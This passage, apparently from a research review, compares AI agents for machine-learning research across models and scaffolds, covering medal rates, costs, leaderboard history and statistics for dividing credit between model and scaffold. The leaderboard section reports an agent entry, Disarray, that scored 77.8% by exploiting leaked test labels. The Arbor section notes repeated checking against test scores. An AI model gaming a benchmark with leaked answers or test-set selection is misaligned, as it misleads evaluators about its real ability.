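The comparison used the set of 30 MLE-bench competitions that includes the four repaired ones. Each run had 24 hours, and a run without a valid submission counted as the worst possible result. The table gives the medal rate followed by the average percentile. A dash means Brilliantov and colleagues report no result for that pair.

| Agent | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
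|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 60.0% / 72.8 | 62.5% / 69.7 | 44.4% / 58.5 | 17.8% / 32.4 |
| Arbor | 60.0% / 68.5 | 45.8% / 59.3 | 50.0% / 61.2 | – |
| AiScientist | 52.2% / 64.2 | 47.1% / 61.4 | 45.6% / 59.1 | 20.0% / 33.0 |
| MLEvolve | 50.0% / 63.9 | 39.2% / 54.3 | 26.7% / 42.5 | 22.2% / 42.9 |
| ScienceFlow | – | 24.4% / 47.6 | 34.4% / 50.0 | – |

With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of runs, compared with 47.1% for the best rival, AiScientist, a difference of 15.4 points (95% interval 8.7 to 21.9). Across all 13 combinations of rival and model, Malena won significantly more medals in seven, and there was no significant difference in the other six.

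The results with other models are much closer. With Kimi K3, Arbor and Malena tied on medals, and the interval of 5.6 points either side is narrow enough to be evidence that the two are similar. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor was 5.6 points ahead, and the upper end of the interval is a lead of 13.3 points. With Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, MLEvolve had the highest medal rate and beat Malena by 10.5 percentile points, the only significant result against Malena on either measure.

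Brilliantov and colleagues had also used GLM 5.2 for most of their work on Malena, on 29 of the same 30 competitions. This may have helped Malena, because they knew how the model behaves in their scaffold. However, they entered Malena with its job tools even though it had scored slightly better without them.

Malena's lead also depended on task difficulty. Brilliantov and colleagues grouped the competitions by how hard they had proved for the agents, and the lead was clearest in a group of seven that were fairly hard but not the hardest. On the five easiest, all the systems compared came close to the ceiling by the end of the run.

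### Finding a good program and submitting it

Some of the rivals' losses came from choosing the wrong submission. With Kimi K3, MLEvolve produced a medal-winning program in 63.3% of runs, close to Malena's 65.6%, but submitted one in only 50.0%, compared with Malena's 60.0%. With GLM 5.2, the submissions MLEvolve chose were 15.4 percentile points behind Malena's, while the best it produced were 6.7 points behind, so more than half of its deficit came from selection.

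Like AIDE, MLEvolve submits the program with the best validation score, although its programs may calculate that score differently. ScienceFlow also had a large selection gap with GLM 5.2, at 11.2 percentile points. A more reliable way to compare finished programs might help these two systems more than a better search would.

Arbor and AiScientist selected well from the programs they produced. Their selection gaps with GLM 5.2 were 1.4 and 1.0 points, slightly smaller than Malena's 1.8, so they scored lower than Malena because their best programs were worse. In AiScientist, the agent itself compares the candidates before submitting, and its logs include some careful comparisons. In one case, it chose a blend of two models because the blend scored 0.944 on held-out data, compared with 0.942 and 0.938 for the individual models.

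### Research tasks where agents can check their scores

Brilliantov and colleagues also compared three of the systems on 40 tasks from NatureBench. The agents had eight hours, twice the benchmark's usual limit. A run succeeded if its best score beat the task's published result by a set margin.

| Model | Malena | AiScientist | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 21.7% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 26.7% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

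Malena and AiScientist performed too similarly to tell which is better. Even the 4.2-point difference with GLM 5.2 amounts to fewer than two of the 40 tasks, and the intervals overlap widely. Both did about twice as well as MLEvolve.

These are oracle scores, so MLEvolve's poor results suggest that selection is not its only weakness. But MLEvolve checked its score less often, with a median of 8 checks per run, compared with 16 for Malena and 18 for AiScientist. More checks mean more chances to record a high score, and Brilliantov and colleagues acknowledge that having fewer may have put MLEvolve at a disadvantage.

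### The price of one long session

With GLM 5.2, the model calls for a Kaggle run cost about $12.12 for Malena and $1.95 for AiScientist. The two systems read and wrote similar amounts of new text, but Malena cost more because it uses a single session and sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, while AiScientist repeatedly starts new, shorter sessions.

Providers usually charge less for text that the model has recently processed. None of the systems recorded how much text qualified for this discount, so Brilliantov and colleagues estimated the amount and assumed it was billed at a tenth of the normal price. At GLM 5.2's normal price of about $0.35 per million input tokens, resending 500,000 discounted tokens would cost 1.7 cents per turn, or about $8.70 over 500 turns.

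Hardware costs more than the model calls. Brilliantov and colleagues estimate that 24 hours on an A100 costs $24 to $85, depending on the provider. A Malena run costs six times as much as an AiScientist run in model calls alone, but only 12% to 39% more once the GPU is included. With Kimi K3, whose output tokens cost far more, MLEvolve was the most expensive system because its many calls produce a lot of output.

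### How the plain agent searches

Most specialised systems impose a search structure because their designers doubt that a model will search well by itself. To see what the model does without one, Brilliantov and colleagues examined runs of Malena, AiScientist, MLEvolve and short coding sessions on ten competitions. They took snapshots of the code during each run. GLM 5.2 then labelled the machine learning techniques in each snapshot and sorted them into 13 categories, such as data preparation, model architecture and ensembling (combining several models).

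They then tracked how the mix of categories changed, giving more weight to recent additions. At a fraction *x* of the way through a run, a technique that first appeared at fraction *f* has the weight

$$w=0.5^{(x-f)/0.25}$$

so a technique counts half as much once another quarter of the run has passed.

Malena and AiScientist began with a fairly even mix of techniques. Later they shifted towards techniques that get more performance from existing models, especially ensembling, and Malena shifted more than AiScientist. MLEvolve's mix hardly changed after the first tenth of the run.

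Brilliantov and colleagues also measured how unusual each technique was. For a given competition, the rarity of technique *c* is

$$\text{rarity}(c)=1-\frac{n_c}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of runs that used the technique and $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of runs by all the agents. If 4 out of 40 runs used it, its rarity is 0.9. Malena and MLEvolve used the rarest techniques overall.

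In a competition on detecting eye disease in photographs, for example, Malena used its own models' predictions on unlabelled test images as extra training labels. It did this with both GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, while no run of the other three agents did so in that competition. With GLM 5.2, Malena repeated the process over several rounds and then tried up to 324 combinations of the resulting models.

The analysis shows that a coding agent can explore unusual ideas and shift towards refinement without a search policy built to produce either behaviour. It doesn't explain why Malena scored higher, since MLEvolve also used rare techniques and AiScientist also shifted towards refinement, yet both usually scored lower with the two models in this analysis. The task also strongly influenced what the agents worked on. In some competitions, every agent concentrated on building input features, whatever its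 search method.

### Whether the rivals had a fair chance

Brilliantov and colleagues built Malena, and they acknowledge that they may have spent more effort on it than on the other systems. They also ran the other systems with models that the original developers may never have tried. In response, they describe how they repaired and tested those systems.

Some of the repairs were essential. All of MLEvolve's requests for structured answers failed with GLM 5.2 because of how the model was set up to respond, and GLM 5.2 rejected some of ScienceFlow's requests for a different reason. Brilliantov and colleagues fixed both problems before the contest.

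Reasoning effort also made a large difference. With DeepSeek V4 Flash at maximum effort, MLEvolve won no medals on a set of ten competitions. At medium effort, it won medals in 25.0% of runs. The model wrote about a fifth as much reasoning per call, so MLEvolve completed an average of 63 search steps instead of 19. About the same share of its programs had bugs, so the improvement came from having more attempts.

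Brilliantov and colleagues used medium reasoning effort for DeepSeek V4 Flash in the contest and maximum effort for the other three models. They describe the problem as specific to DeepSeek V4 Flash, but they don't report testing the others at medium effort. If shorter reasoning also gave MLEvolve many more attempts with GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, Malena's lead would shrink.

The tuning tests on ScienceFlow and Arbor found no reliable improvement. With GLM 5.2, ScienceFlow's oracle medal rate was 43.9% using one worker and 40.0% using the usual two. Giving Arbor's experiments 12 hours instead of four left its medal rate at 12.5%, but the interval ran from 0% to 50%. Turning off Arbor's rule for stopping early changed the medal rate from 50.0% (interval 0% to 100%) to 43.8%. Tests this small could easily miss an important setting. Brilliantov and colleagues report no tuning test for AiScientist,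 the strongest rival with GLM 5.2.

Their reply makes obvious faults less likely, but it doesn't show that each system ran at its best. A stronger test would have each system's developers configure it for the same models before the comparison.

### What the rivals' developers report

Chen and colleagues tested AiScientist on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 low-complexity competitions. It won medals in 81.8% of runs, whether it used GLM-5 or Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, won medals in 68.2%. Chen and colleagues call the Codex result a reference point because the models differ. AiScientist's lead in medals is more impressive if GPT-5.5 is the stronger model. However, Codex won gold in 47.0% of runs, more often than AiScientist did with either model.

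Jin and colleagues report a medal rate of 86.4% for Arbor on the same competitions, this time with GPT-5.5 itself. They took the Codex result from Chen and colleagues, who used a different type of GPU. Because both papers rely on the same three rounds of Codex runs, they aren't independent evidence that coding agents do worse.

The EPFL and Apple study used mostly harder competitions, which may explain some of the conflict with its results. The coding agents also differed. Malena did worse when ablations removed its tools for reporting the remaining time and managing jobs, so systems described as "a plain coding agent" can get quite different results. Chen and colleagues found that Codex improved quickly in the first few hours and then levelled off, while AiScientist kept improving. Losing track of the remaining time could explain why Codex levelled off, but nobody has tested this.

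Malena may not need the shared files that AiScientist depends on. When Chen and colleagues removed those files from AiScientist, its medal rate with GLM-5 fell by 31.8 percentage points, or seven of the 22 competitions. AiScientist needs the files because each specialist starts with little information about what the others have done. Malena can keep the same information in one conversation, or in a summary of it.

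The conflict is harder to explain for ScienceFlow. *ScienceFlow* reports a medal rate of 70.2% on all 75 MLE-bench competitions, whereas Brilliantov and colleagues measured 24.4% with GLM 5.2 and 34.4% with DeepSeek V4 Flash on their 30. Even if ScienceFlow had won a medal in every run on the 22 low-complexity competitions, it would have needed medals in about 58% of runs on the other 53 to reach 70.2% overall. The mix of easy and hard competitions is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. The model, the hardware or the configuration probably explains much of the rest, which is another reason to doubt that ScienceFlow ran at its best in the contest.

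### Arbor on tasks outside Kaggle

Jin and colleagues also compared Arbor with coding agents on six research tasks. Each agent had 48 hours, and Codex and Claude Code ran in a mode designed to keep them working without human input. Two tasks are to improve the training of a language model, two are to improve another agent's scaffold, and two are to improve a program that generates problems for testing AI models. The generated problems should be hard but solvable, so the score is the percentage a model solves in at least one of four attempts minus the percentage it solves in a single attempt.

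| Task and measure | Starting point | Codex (GPT-5.5) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Arbor (Opus 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser, training steps (lower is better) | 3,325 | 3,325 | 3,287.5 | 3,237.5 |
| Model architecture, loss (lower is better) | 1.098 | 1.083 | 1.033 | 1.028 |
| Terminal agent, tasks passed | 69.8% | 73.6% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| Web search agent, correct answers | 45.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 67.7% |
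| Search problems, score | 5.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| Maths problems, score | 1.0 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 20.8 |

Arbor came first on all six tasks. Only the comparison with Claude Code uses the same model, and in that comparison the relative differences are smallest on the two training tasks. Arbor's loss on the architecture task was only 0.005 lower than Claude Code's. Its larger leads are on tasks that differ greatly from Kaggle competitions, so they don't directly contradict the EPFL and Apple results.

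Some of Arbor's lead may come from how it uses the test data. It searches with a separate development set, but keeps a change only if it also improves the test score. It can make this check up to 20 times, once per cycle. If it picked the best of 20 equally good versions, luck could add as much as 11 points to its score on the 53 terminal tasks, almost twice its lead over Claude Code. On the 300 web search questions, luck could add only about five points, far less than Arbor's lead of 14.3, so that result is good evidence that Arbor's design helped on web search.

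In each of these studies, the researchers' own system had the best overall result. This can happen without cheating, because researchers find more faults in a system they use every day and choose tasks that matter to its design. A comparison run by people who built none of the systems would be stronger evidence than another one run by a developer.

### Vendors' coding agents against simple loops

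Anthropic and OpenAI put a lot of work into their coding agents. In February 2026, METR tested whether these agents outperform the scaffolds it normally uses. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a basic loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's own scaffold.

METR measures performance by time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It records how long skilled people take to complete each task, then fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as that time increases.

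METR resampled its results to judge whether chance could explain the differences. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were almost even. Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was probably somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A figure close to 50% means the two estimates were nearly equal. It doesn't show how precise they were, so these percentages alone can't rule out a moderate benefit from Claude Code.

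METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens. Opus 4.5 originally had a limit of 8 million tokens, and its results in Claude Code still seemed to be rising near that limit. METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens and the preliminary horizon barely changed, so more tokens seem unlikely to give Claude Code a large advantage on these tasks.

The comparison is not simply between elaborate and basic scaffolds. Codex is a fairly simple loop, while Triframe is more complex. Before each action in Triframe, one model call gives advice, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Claude Code is mainly a loop but can start subagents. METR's preliminary measurements are another sign that the best scaffold depends on the model. They suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 does better in Triframe.

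Two behaviours in METR's logs may explain why the vendors' agents did not do better. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended by offering further help. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. People usually supervise these products and can ask for another attempt, but METR's tests had no user.

METR used GPT-5 instead of the version trained specifically for Codex, which might have done better with Codex. It also says that both vendors' agents might do better if prompted to keep going. The tasks include software engineering and cybersecurity as well as machine learning, and many have a definite correct solution, so the results may not hold for open-ended research. Brilliantov and colleagues cite similar evidence from software engineering. Sghaier and colleagues found no significant improvement on SWE-bench, a set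 of real programming problems, across 35 releases of coding scaffolds when the model stayed the same.

### Coding agents on unsolved research tasks

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests agents on tasks closer to original research. It uses five award-winning or highlighted conference papers from 2025, with each paper's new method removed from its code. The agent receives the data, existing baselines and scoring scripts, and has to invent a method that beats the baselines. The tasks cover continual learning, reinforcement learning, text processing for materials science, searching across images and text, and explaining predictions about time series. Each runs on a single GPU for up to 24 hours.

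Garikaparthi and colleagues ran their own GPT-5 agent three times on each task. It beat the baseline in only one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%, and completed 26.5% of the 39 subtasks on average. Its performance stopped improving after about nine hours. But one run on the time series task did better than the method in the original paper, so the agent could sometimes produce an excellent result, but not reliably.

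The gap between the best results and the usual ones was similar with two vendors' scaffolds, Claude Code running Opus 4.5 and Codex running GPT-5.2. The model changed along with the scaffold each time, so this is not a matched comparison. A better scaffold could have hidden the effect of a less suitable model, or the reverse.

Fifteen runs are also too few to show moderate improvements. An agent that succeeded 20% of the time, three times the observed rate, would still have about a 17% chance of succeeding no more than once in 15 runs. Researchers would need many more runs, with the same model in both scaffolds, to detect a difference of that size.

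## Leaderboards and the division of credit between model and scaffold

The best-known record of progress on open-ended machine learning tasks is the official MLE-bench leaderboard, where developers submit their own results. Its top medal rate rose from 17.1% in October 2024 to 61.3% in January 2026, and to 77.8% a month later in an entry that exploited leaked test answers. Almost everything about the agents changed over those sixteen months, so the rise alone can't show how much of it came from better models and how much from better scaffolds.

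### What changed between the entries

The table shows selected entries. The GPU details, except for AIDE's, come from *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which lists published results alongside its own. A dash means the hardware for that entry is unclear.

| Date | Scaffold | Model | Hours | GPU | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | A10 | 17.1% |
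| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | – | 31.6% |
| Sep 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek R1 | 12 | A800 | 36.4% |
| Oct 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | A800 | 43.6% |
| Dec 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 | two RTX 4090s | 56.4% |
| Dec 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | – | 59.6% |
| Jan 2026 | PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5 in some parts | 24 | – | 61.3% |
| Feb 2026 | Disarray | four models combined | 24 | – | 77.8% |
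| Feb 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | – | 61.3% |

Disarray's developers acknowledge that it uses leaked labels, which several of the competitions contain. The benchmark's maintainers know about the leaks but have postponed fixing them to avoid invalidating earlier entries.

Time and hardware can matter as much as a new model. PiEvolve appears on the leaderboard twice with the same models, at 52.0% after 12 hours and 61.3% after 24. The 70.2% medal rate in *ScienceFlow* came from runs with up to two GPUs per task. *ScienceFlow* estimates from records of each task's GPU use that a limit of one would have cut the rate to 63.6%, slightly below the 65.3% that MLEvolve achieved with Gemini 3.1 Pro in half the time. Disk space can matter too. Under a limit of 32 GiB per task, the estimated rate would have been 59.1% if the scaffold had saved full copies of its workspace instead of only the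 changes.

The number of attempts can have an even larger effect. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks*, o1-preview with AIDE won a medal in 34.1% of competitions when it had eight attempts at each and any of them could count. The top entry of July 2025, a multi-agent system that ran for 36 hours per competition, scored about the same. A scaffold could get the full gain from extra attempts only if it picked the medal-winning attempt itself.

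Chen and colleagues' own system, Pro² Agent, keeps a list of the problems that seem to be limiting performance and runs experiments to test possible solutions. One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, writes and reviews the code, while a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, supervises, so there is no single model to compare with another entry's. Pro² Agent also ran only once per time budget, whereas the leaderboard's maintainers recommend at least three runs. It won 53 medals in 24 hours (70.7%) and 57 in 48 hours (76.0%). The three 24-hour runs of the same setup in *ScienceFlow* won 54, 53 and 51 medals, so chance could account for much of Pro² Agent's gain from the longer budget. Chen and colleagues describe the published results as context, not as a controlled comparison.

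Part of the benchmark may also have become so easy that it no longer separates the leading agents. On the 22 low-complexity competitions, six of the ten results in *ScienceFlow*'s table are 80.3%, and those six come from five scaffolds and at least four models. Differences among these agents now come mostly from the harder competitions.

### Entries that share a model or a scaffold

The table combines the official leaderboard with later results listed in *ScienceFlow*. Some entries differ only in the model or only in the scaffold, at least by name.

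| What stayed the same | What changed | Medal rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | AIDE to R&D-Agent | 17.1% to 22.4% | +5.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | ML-Master to InternAgent | 29.3% to 36.4% | +7.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Famou-Agent to Famou-Agent 2.0 | 43.6% to 59.6% | +16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AIBuildAI to Iris | 63.1% to 64.9% | +1.8 |
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview to GPT-5 | 22.4% to 35.1% | +12.7 |
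| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 59.6% to 64.4% | +4.9 |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.3% to 65.3% | +4.0 |

The scaffold changes raised scores by 1.8 to 16.0 points and the model changes by 4.0 to 12.7, so neither component was consistently more important. The comparisons are not matched, since R&D-Agent had 24 hours with o1-preview but only 12 with GPT-5, and Iris had half as long as AIBuildAI. R&D-Agent's scaffold may also have changed under the same name in the four months between its two entries. Developers have little reason to submit a new version that did worse, so the leaderboard probably overstates the usual benefit of changing either component.

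Naming can also make an unchanged scaffold look new. *ScienceFlow* lists the 59.6% result under "Famou-Agent", although the official leaderboard assigns it to version 2.0. A reader of that table would think both the scaffold and the model changed before the next Famou result, when only the model did. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), quoting the June 2026 leaderboard, lists both entries under version 2.0. On the low-complexity competitions, the newer model raised the medal rate from 75.8% to 80.3%, or three more medals in 66 attempts.

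The Famou entries make up the longest chain. The new scaffold added 16.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then the new model added 4.9. In that order, the scaffold accounts for about three quarters of the total gain, but its share could be different if the model had changed first. The leaderboard has no entry for the original Famou-Agent with Gemini 3 Pro, which would be needed to calculate that split. If that combination had scored 58%, changing the model first would attribute 14.4 points to the model and 6.4 to the scaffold.

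In PostTrainBench, agents train four base language models to do better on seven tests, including mathematics and code generation. In the results that Chen and colleagues reproduce, six models ran in Claude Code, with average scores from 28.6 for Opus 4.7 to 41.8 for Fable 5. This gives some idea of how much the model matters when the scaffold is the same. But none of those models also ran in another scaffold, so the results don't show how much Claude Code contributed.

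### Dividing the credit in a two-by-two experiment

Dividing the credit between model and scaffold requires all the combinations. *DeltaML-Bench* has them for two models and two scaffolds. In the six-hour setting, the success rates were:

| | Modular | ARG |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.5% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.4% | 33.9% |

If a team replaces Claude under Modular with GPT-5 under ARG, its success rate rises by 9.4 points, from 24.5% to 33.9%. (It is a coincidence that this equals GPT-5's success rate under Modular.) The team can change either the model or the scaffold first.

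| Order | Scaffold's credit | Model's credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold first | 30.2 − 24.5 = 5.7 | 33.9 − 30.2 = 3.7 | 9.4 |
| Model first | 33.9 − 9.4 = 24.5 | 9.4 − 24.5 = −15.1 | 9.4 |
| Average of both orders | 15.1 | −5.7 | 9.4 |

The scaffold's credit is more than four times as large in one order as in the other. The model's credit changes sign. Averaging over the orders is a standard solution from game theory, known as the Shapley value. It treats both components alike and always adds up to the total, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. The difference between the orders is the interaction, which is the scaffold's effect with GPT-5 minus its effect with Claude:

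$$(33.9-9.4)-(30.2-24.5)=24.5-5.7=18.8$$

If the interaction were zero, both orders would divide the credit the same way. Here it is 18.8 points, and averaging the two orders adds 9.4 points to the smaller of the scaffold's two credits and 9.4 to the smaller of the model's.

Which model is better depends on the scaffold, and a single figure for the model hides this. The average of −5.7 points seems to suggest that switching to GPT-5 was a mistake, but it was a mistake only under Modular. No user would see a loss of 5.7 points, because that figure averages the results from two scaffolds and a user runs only one at a time.

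An interaction this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Its standard error would be about 6 percentage points if the 192 runs behind each rate were independent. The interaction also remains when the rates are converted to odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Statisticians often compare odds because going from 10% to 20% may be harder than going from 40% to 50%. ARG multiplied Claude's odds by about 1.3 and GPT-5's by about 4.9.

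The twelve-hour results show the risk of relying on averages. The scaffold's average credit is 15.2 points, almost the same as before, but the interaction has grown to 36.5 points and the model's average credit has moved from −5.7 to +11.0. Claude's unusually short ARG runs in that setting may have caused part of these changes.

The interaction also depends on the kind of task. In the six-hour setting, it was 5.5 points on the nine tabular and miscellaneous tasks, where ARG helped both models, and 40.6 points on the eight time series tasks, where ARG helped only GPT-5. These figures are rough because each group has so few tasks, and *DeltaML-Bench* does not identify a model capability that would explain the pattern.

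### Why shares of variance depend on what was tested

With more than two models or scaffolds there are too many possible changes to list, so researchers usually divide up the variance instead. They write the score of model *m* in scaffold *s* as

$$y_{ms}=\mu+a_m+b_s+c_{ms}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how far the model's average lies from it, $b_s$ is the same for the scaffold, and $c_{ms}$ is the part of the score that these three terms leave unexplained. That last part is the interaction, mixed with chance. A component's share is the average of its squared terms divided by the total for all three components.

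The table applies this to *DeltaML-Bench* and to the contest Brilliantov and colleagues ran on 30 Kaggle competitions. For the contest, it uses Malena, AiScientist and MLEvolve, the three systems they tested with every model. The shares were calculated from the published rates and may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Results | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
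| *DeltaML-Bench*, six hours | 9% | 65% | 25% |
| *DeltaML-Bench*, twelve hours | 18% | 34% | 49% |
| Kaggle contest, four models | 78% | 10% | 11% |
| Kaggle contest, without Gemma 4 31B | 39% | 47% | 13% |

Leaving out Gemma, a small model, raises the share of performance explained by the scaffold in the Kaggle contest from 10% to 47%. Gemma scored far below the other models in every scaffold, so including it makes the choice of model look much more important. Adding a very poor scaffold would make the choice of scaffold look more important. Any such percentage is therefore incomplete without a list of the models and scaffolds compared.

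### Thirteen scaffolds on nine benchmarks

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) carried out a much larger decomposition in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. Most of their data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that runs many models on nine benchmarks, usually in one general-purpose scaffold and one or two designed for the benchmark. The data cover 29,923 task attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, counting the same model at different reasoning-effort settings as separate models.

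They asked whether a ranking of models would stay the same with other tasks and other scaffolds. To answer this, they fitted a statistical model to the log of the odds that an attempt succeeds. It has separate terms for the task, the model, the scaffold and each pair of these. The reliability of a ranking of models, which runs from 0 to 1, is then

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

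Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ is the variance from models suiting particular tasks, and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds. The remaining variance is $\sigma_e^2$, and $n_i$ and $n_a$ are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. The formula leaves out any benefit a scaffold gives every model equally, because that doesn't change the ranking.

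Adding tasks shrinks two of the terms but not $\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a$. If $\sigma_M^2$ and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ are equal, the reliability with two scaffolds can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67, however many tasks there are. With eight scaffolds, the limit rises to 0.89. In the HAL data, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability on any benchmark by less than 0.1.

Hardy and colleagues found that the benchmarks rank complete systems very reliably (0.935 to 0.994) but the underlying models much less reliably (0.148 to 0.841). Both can be true because a good match between a model and a scaffold improves the system but distorts a ranking of the models themselves. The MLE-bench leaderboard may likewise show reliably which finished agent wins more medals for a given budget without showing which model or scaffold is better.

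They also estimated how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds would agree when both run the same tasks. With many tasks, this agreement approaches $\sigma_M^2/(\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2)$. It ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents rerun the code of published papers to reproduce their results. The 95% intervals are wide (0.004 to 0.577 and 0.631 to 0.947, respectively) but don't overlap. How much the scaffold affects the ranking of models therefore seems to depend strongly on the benchmark.

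Across all nine benchmarks, the data did not show whether models or scaffolds differed more in overall performance (the probability was about 50% either way). There was better evidence, with a probability of 84%, that scaffolds differed more than models in which tasks they helped with. Two scaffolds can therefore have similar average scores while solving different tasks, and comparing their averages would then miss much of the scaffold's effect.

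Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and on some benchmarks few models ran in more than one. Hardy and colleagues warn that this weakens the estimates for individual benchmarks. They also note that any ranking is less reliable when the models have similar abilities, just as removing Gemma lowered the model's share in the Kaggle contest.

### Performance for the price

*Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used data from the same leaderboard but took cost into account. In the most extreme cases, switching from HAL's general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, a difference that a comparison of accuracy alone would miss. Gundlach and colleagues estimate elsewhere that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold per year, so such a switch would be equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

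They first used a regression to predict the log odds of success from the benchmark and the log of the cost. It had an adjusted R² of 0.519, meaning it explained about half of the variance after a correction for the number of variables. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model, so they concluded that scaffolds explain more of the variation in price-performance than models do.

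However, the regression may give scaffolds too much credit. Most scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so their estimated effects could be specific to that benchmark, while each model was assigned a single effect across all benchmarks, even if it was good at programming and poor at browsing. Hardy and colleagues used separate terms for a scaffold's general effect and its effect on a particular benchmark, which may be why they found no clear winner in the same leaderboard's data. The regression also included cost, and because better models often cost more, this may have absorbed some of the credit that would otherwise have gone to the model.

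The results also depend on which scaffolds were in the data. Gundlach and colleagues covered 18 models and mostly compared specialised scaffolds with a single general-purpose one, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. They point out that the specialised scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. They had Claude Opus carry out and review the analysis under their guidance, and call the work a first pass.

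Some of their comparisons don't depend on the regression. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data-driven scientific work, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code made the models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of questions that require several tools, a specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Any two models had only about a 58% chance of ranking in the same order under both scaffolds.

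On CORE-Bench Hard, Gundlach and colleagues found that the models that did best in one specialised scaffold, CORE-Agent, tended to do worse in Claude Code. Hardy and colleagues, however, found their highest agreement between scaffolds on this benchmark. The findings probably differ because the Claude Code results cover only Claude models, whose order can easily reverse when they are close in ability. A calculation over all 34 models on the benchmark also includes much larger differences in ability, which most scaffolds preserve.

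### How far these results apply to machine learning research

Few of the HAL tasks resemble open-ended machine learning. CORE-Bench Hard involves running research code, and ScienceAgentBench includes tasks such as training a model to predict whether a drug is toxic. SciCode requires programs that solve problems from physics, chemistry and other sciences. The remaining benchmarks cover web browsing, general assistance, software bugs, programming contests and airline customer service. Hardy and colleagues treat every task as either solved or not, whereas an agent on an open-ended task can keep raising its score until the budget runs out. A scaffold's rules for stopping and for choosing a submission may therefore matter more on open-ended tasks than in HAL.

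Adding more competitions to MLE-bench's 75 would do little to separate the effects of models and scaffolds while most models appear in one or two scaffolds, run for different numbers of hours and on different hardware. Running the missing combinations of model and scaffold would help more. For the Famou entries, that would take one more set of runs, using the original scaffold with Gemini 3 Pro.

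## How much failure run logs trace to the scaffold

Scores show how often an agent fails, but not why. A run log records every message, command and program output in an attempt, so it can show where the agent went wrong. Only further runs can show whether the agent would have succeeded under another scaffold.

### When a failure belongs to the scaffold

A failure is scaffold-caused if the same model, given the same task and budget, reliably succeeds under another scaffold. A chance failure is one where the same scaffold would often succeed on a rerun. A persistent failure recurs under every scaffold tried, which suggests that the model is the cause, although an untried scaffold might still fix it. On an open-ended task, success has to mean reaching some threshold, such as the score needed for a medal.

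The table shows three invented tasks that one model attempts ten times under each of two scaffolds.

| Task | Successes under scaffold A | Successes under scaffold B | Failures under A are mostly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Scaffold-caused |
| 2 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | Chance |
| 3 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Persistent |

Researchers often have only one run per scaffold. They would then see A fail and B succeed 81% of the time on task 1, but also 16% of the time on task 2. Over dozens of tasks, chance alone will produce several such pairs.

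### The same model at 51.3% and 94.9%

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares scaffolds and their logs on a revised version of CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents rerun the code of published papers. The 39 tasks have correct answers, so they are less open-ended than improving a model's score, but they involve much of the same engineering.

Some failures on the original benchmark came from faulty tasks rather than from the model or the scaffold. Fifteen of its 45 tasks contained errors, such as a wrong reference answer or a dataset that was no longer online. Nadgir and colleagues corrected or removed these tasks before making the comparison below. The numbers in brackets are failures out of 39.

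| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Vendor's coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% (19) | 84.6% (6) | Codex CLI: 94.9% (2) |
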